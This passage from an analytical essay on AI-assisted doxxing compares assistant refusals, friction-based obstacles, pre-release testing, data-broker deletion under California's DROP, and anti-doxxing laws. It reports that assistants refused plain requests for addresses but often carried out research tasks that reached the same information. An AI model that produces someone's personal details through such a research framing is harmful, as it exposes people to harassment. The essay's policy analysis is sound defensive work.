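People-search sites already sell addresses, so a user who has someone's name and is refused the address can buy it within minutes for a few dollars. In published tests, assistants mostly refused plain requests for addresses and phone numbers but often carried out research tasks. They may therefore be most reliable at refusing the requests where refusal achieves the least.

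Refused users may also turn to a worse tool, such as the assistant whose claims were nearly all wrong in the 2025 profiling tests. If a refused user switches from an accurate assistant to an inaccurate one, the real target may be safer while somebody with a similar name gets the angry messages. Companies therefore can't assume that a refusal leaves everyone better off, although this isn't a reason to help.

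### Why a small obstacle may still help

In *Increasing the Transaction Costs of Harassment* (2015), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger explain why even an imperfect obstacle can be useful. They extend the economic idea of transaction costs to the time and effort that any activity requires. They observe that some companies receive fewer complaints because they publish only a postal address. Customers can still write, but many won't bother to find an envelope and a stamp.

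Hartzog and Selinger apply the same reasoning to harassment. Yik Yak, an anonymous social media app, tried to filter out posts that contained somebody's full name. If a post seemed threatening, the app also warned the user and asked whether to publish it. Neither measure could stop a determined person, but the extra step gave people a moment to calm down. Hartzog and Selinger support their argument with examples and don't measure how many people the obstacles stopped.

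The formula for the decision to report someone implies that refusal mostly discourages people with a passing grudge. In the invented example, reporting a stranger with AI cost a total of $22. If a refusal adds half an hour of searching, which the user values at $10, the total rises to $32, and people who value the report at between $22 and $32 give up. The user in the example, who valued it at $60, still goes ahead, as does an obsessive former partner who would spend all weekend searching.

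Even people with only a passing grudge can do serious damage when there are thousands of them. Refusing each of them separately won't prevent a campaign, because once one person finds the target's employer and posts it, nobody else has to search. Obstacles to publishing, such as Yik Yak's filter for names, can work better here because they affect what the whole crowd sees.

Hartzog and Selinger also want to reduce the effort that victims need to defend themselves. They mention that Twitter users could once report spam with a click but had to complete a form to report abuse. Similarly, an AI company could let people report that its assistant was giving out their phone number, without first finding a lawyer. *You [Don’t] Gotta Pay the Troll Toll*, which also applies transaction costs to harassment, describes hypothetical online spaces where harassing someone takes more effort than stopping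 the harassment. For many victims today, a stranger can post their address in seconds, and they may spend months getting it removed.

Extra obstacles can also do harm. Hartzog and Selinger acknowledge that obstacles can lead people to water down strong convictions or suppress unpopular opinions. They also wonder whether companies would have to experiment on users to find the right amount of friction. The same risks apply to an assistant that questions everyone who asks about another person. Having to justify herself to software may humiliate a victim of abuse, and it won't screen out practised liars, who will have answers ready.

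### Testing before release

Companies can also change what their systems do before anyone uses them. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. It wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for doing so. That argument is particularly strong here, because the developer can train and test a model before release, while a business that rents the model may not know what the model can find out about people.

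A useful test would follow a whole investigation of consenting volunteers, not just the first question. It would also need to include reasonable requests, such as the tenant's and the journalist's, because a company that counted only refusals would give its best score to an assistant that never answers a question about anyone. The results should show both how many harmful requests got through and how many reasonable ones failed.

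Lermen and colleagues also suggest that websites hosting people's posts could limit how quickly anyone can download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. AI companies could monitor their services for attempts at deanonymization. But the researchers are pessimistic about blocking such attempts, because the individual steps look harmless.

Limits on downloads apply whatever the user's purpose, so they are harder to get around by giving a false reason. For the same reason, a site that prevented strangers from collecting 10,000 posts would also have made BBC Eye's investigation harder, unless it gave journalists separate access.

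### Deleting the records

California residents can try to reduce the supply of their personal data. Under the state's Delete Act, they can use a free website called DROP (the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform) to send one deletion request to every registered data broker. Data brokers, which include many people-search sites, collect and sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with. Jackson (2026), in *California's Privacy Delete Button*, notes that the list contains more than 600 brokers, and that reporters had found 35 that used code to hide their deletion pages from Google's results.

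California's DROP website opened in January 2026. According to *Check DROP status*, a page run by the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, brokers had to start processing deletion requests on August 1, and results could take up to 90 days to appear. In November the agency announced that more than 600,000 people had used the system, with an average of over 200 deletions each. Tobin (2026) points out in *The Fine Print* that the brokers themselves report whether they have deleted something. The Markup, which published *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), asked readers in June to help test whether brokers would comply.

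If each of the average user's 200 deletions came from a different broker, about a third of the registered brokers have deleted that person's record. Some of the rest may never have had one. But the 600,000 users are only about 1.5% of California's population, and a person must request deletion before someone searches for them.

The law also leaves gaps that matter for doxxing. Tobin explains that "deleted" means only that the broker has removed the information that the law doesn't exempt. California's privacy law excludes much of the information publicly available in government records, so a broker may be able to keep an address from a property register. In effect, the law treats information as needing less protection once it is public, contrary to the theory of contextual integrity. An agent can also read old posts, news articles and relatives' pages that never passed through a broker.

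Deletion still has an advantage over refusal, because it makes a record unavailable to every tool that would have used it. No one can use an open-weight model to buy an address from a site that has deleted it. For someone who mainly fears a stranger coming to their home, removing their address from several hundred companies' records may help more than getting one assistant to withhold it.

### Laws against doxxing

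Several governments have made doxxing a crime. Their laws differ in which step they punish and what the prosecutor must prove:

- Germany added an offence to its criminal code in 2021. It applies when someone spreads personal data in a way that is likely, and in the circumstances intended, to expose a person to certain crimes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the data weren't generally accessible.
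- The Netherlands has punished doxxing since January 2024, with up to two years in prison. The offence covers obtaining identifying data as well as spreading it, if the person does so to frighten someone, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder them in their work.
- Hong Kong changed its privacy law in 2021, after both sides in the 2019 protests had published their opponents' details. Disclosing data without consent, with intent to cause harm or recklessness about it, can lead to two years in prison, or five if the target or a relative suffers harm. The privacy commissioner can also order websites to remove the material.

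German law sets a lower maximum sentence if the information was already public but doesn't accept this as a defence, which is close to Nissenbaum's view. The Dutch law applies earliest, since someone who asks an assistant for a critic's address in order to frighten the critic could commit the offence before publishing anything. Prosecutors would still have to prove that intention and would need a reason to look at the conversation.

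Hong Kong's privacy commissioner has reported large falls in the number of doxxing cases since the law changed. But the mass protests had already ended, and a national security law had made many people afraid to post about politics at all. The commissioner's power to have posts removed within days may have helped more than the threat of prison. These influences are hard to separate, so the decline is weak evidence that a similar law would work elsewhere.

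A criminal law can deter people whom a refusal wouldn't stop, since it applies whichever tool they use. It works poorly against anonymous doxxers and people in other countries. It also barely applies to most denunciations. Someone who privately emails an employer a true account of what an employee posted hasn't spread the employee's address or encouraged anyone to attack them. In Germany that email probably wouldn't count as doxxing under the criminal law, even if an assistant had found the employer, written the accusation and helped to end the employee's career.
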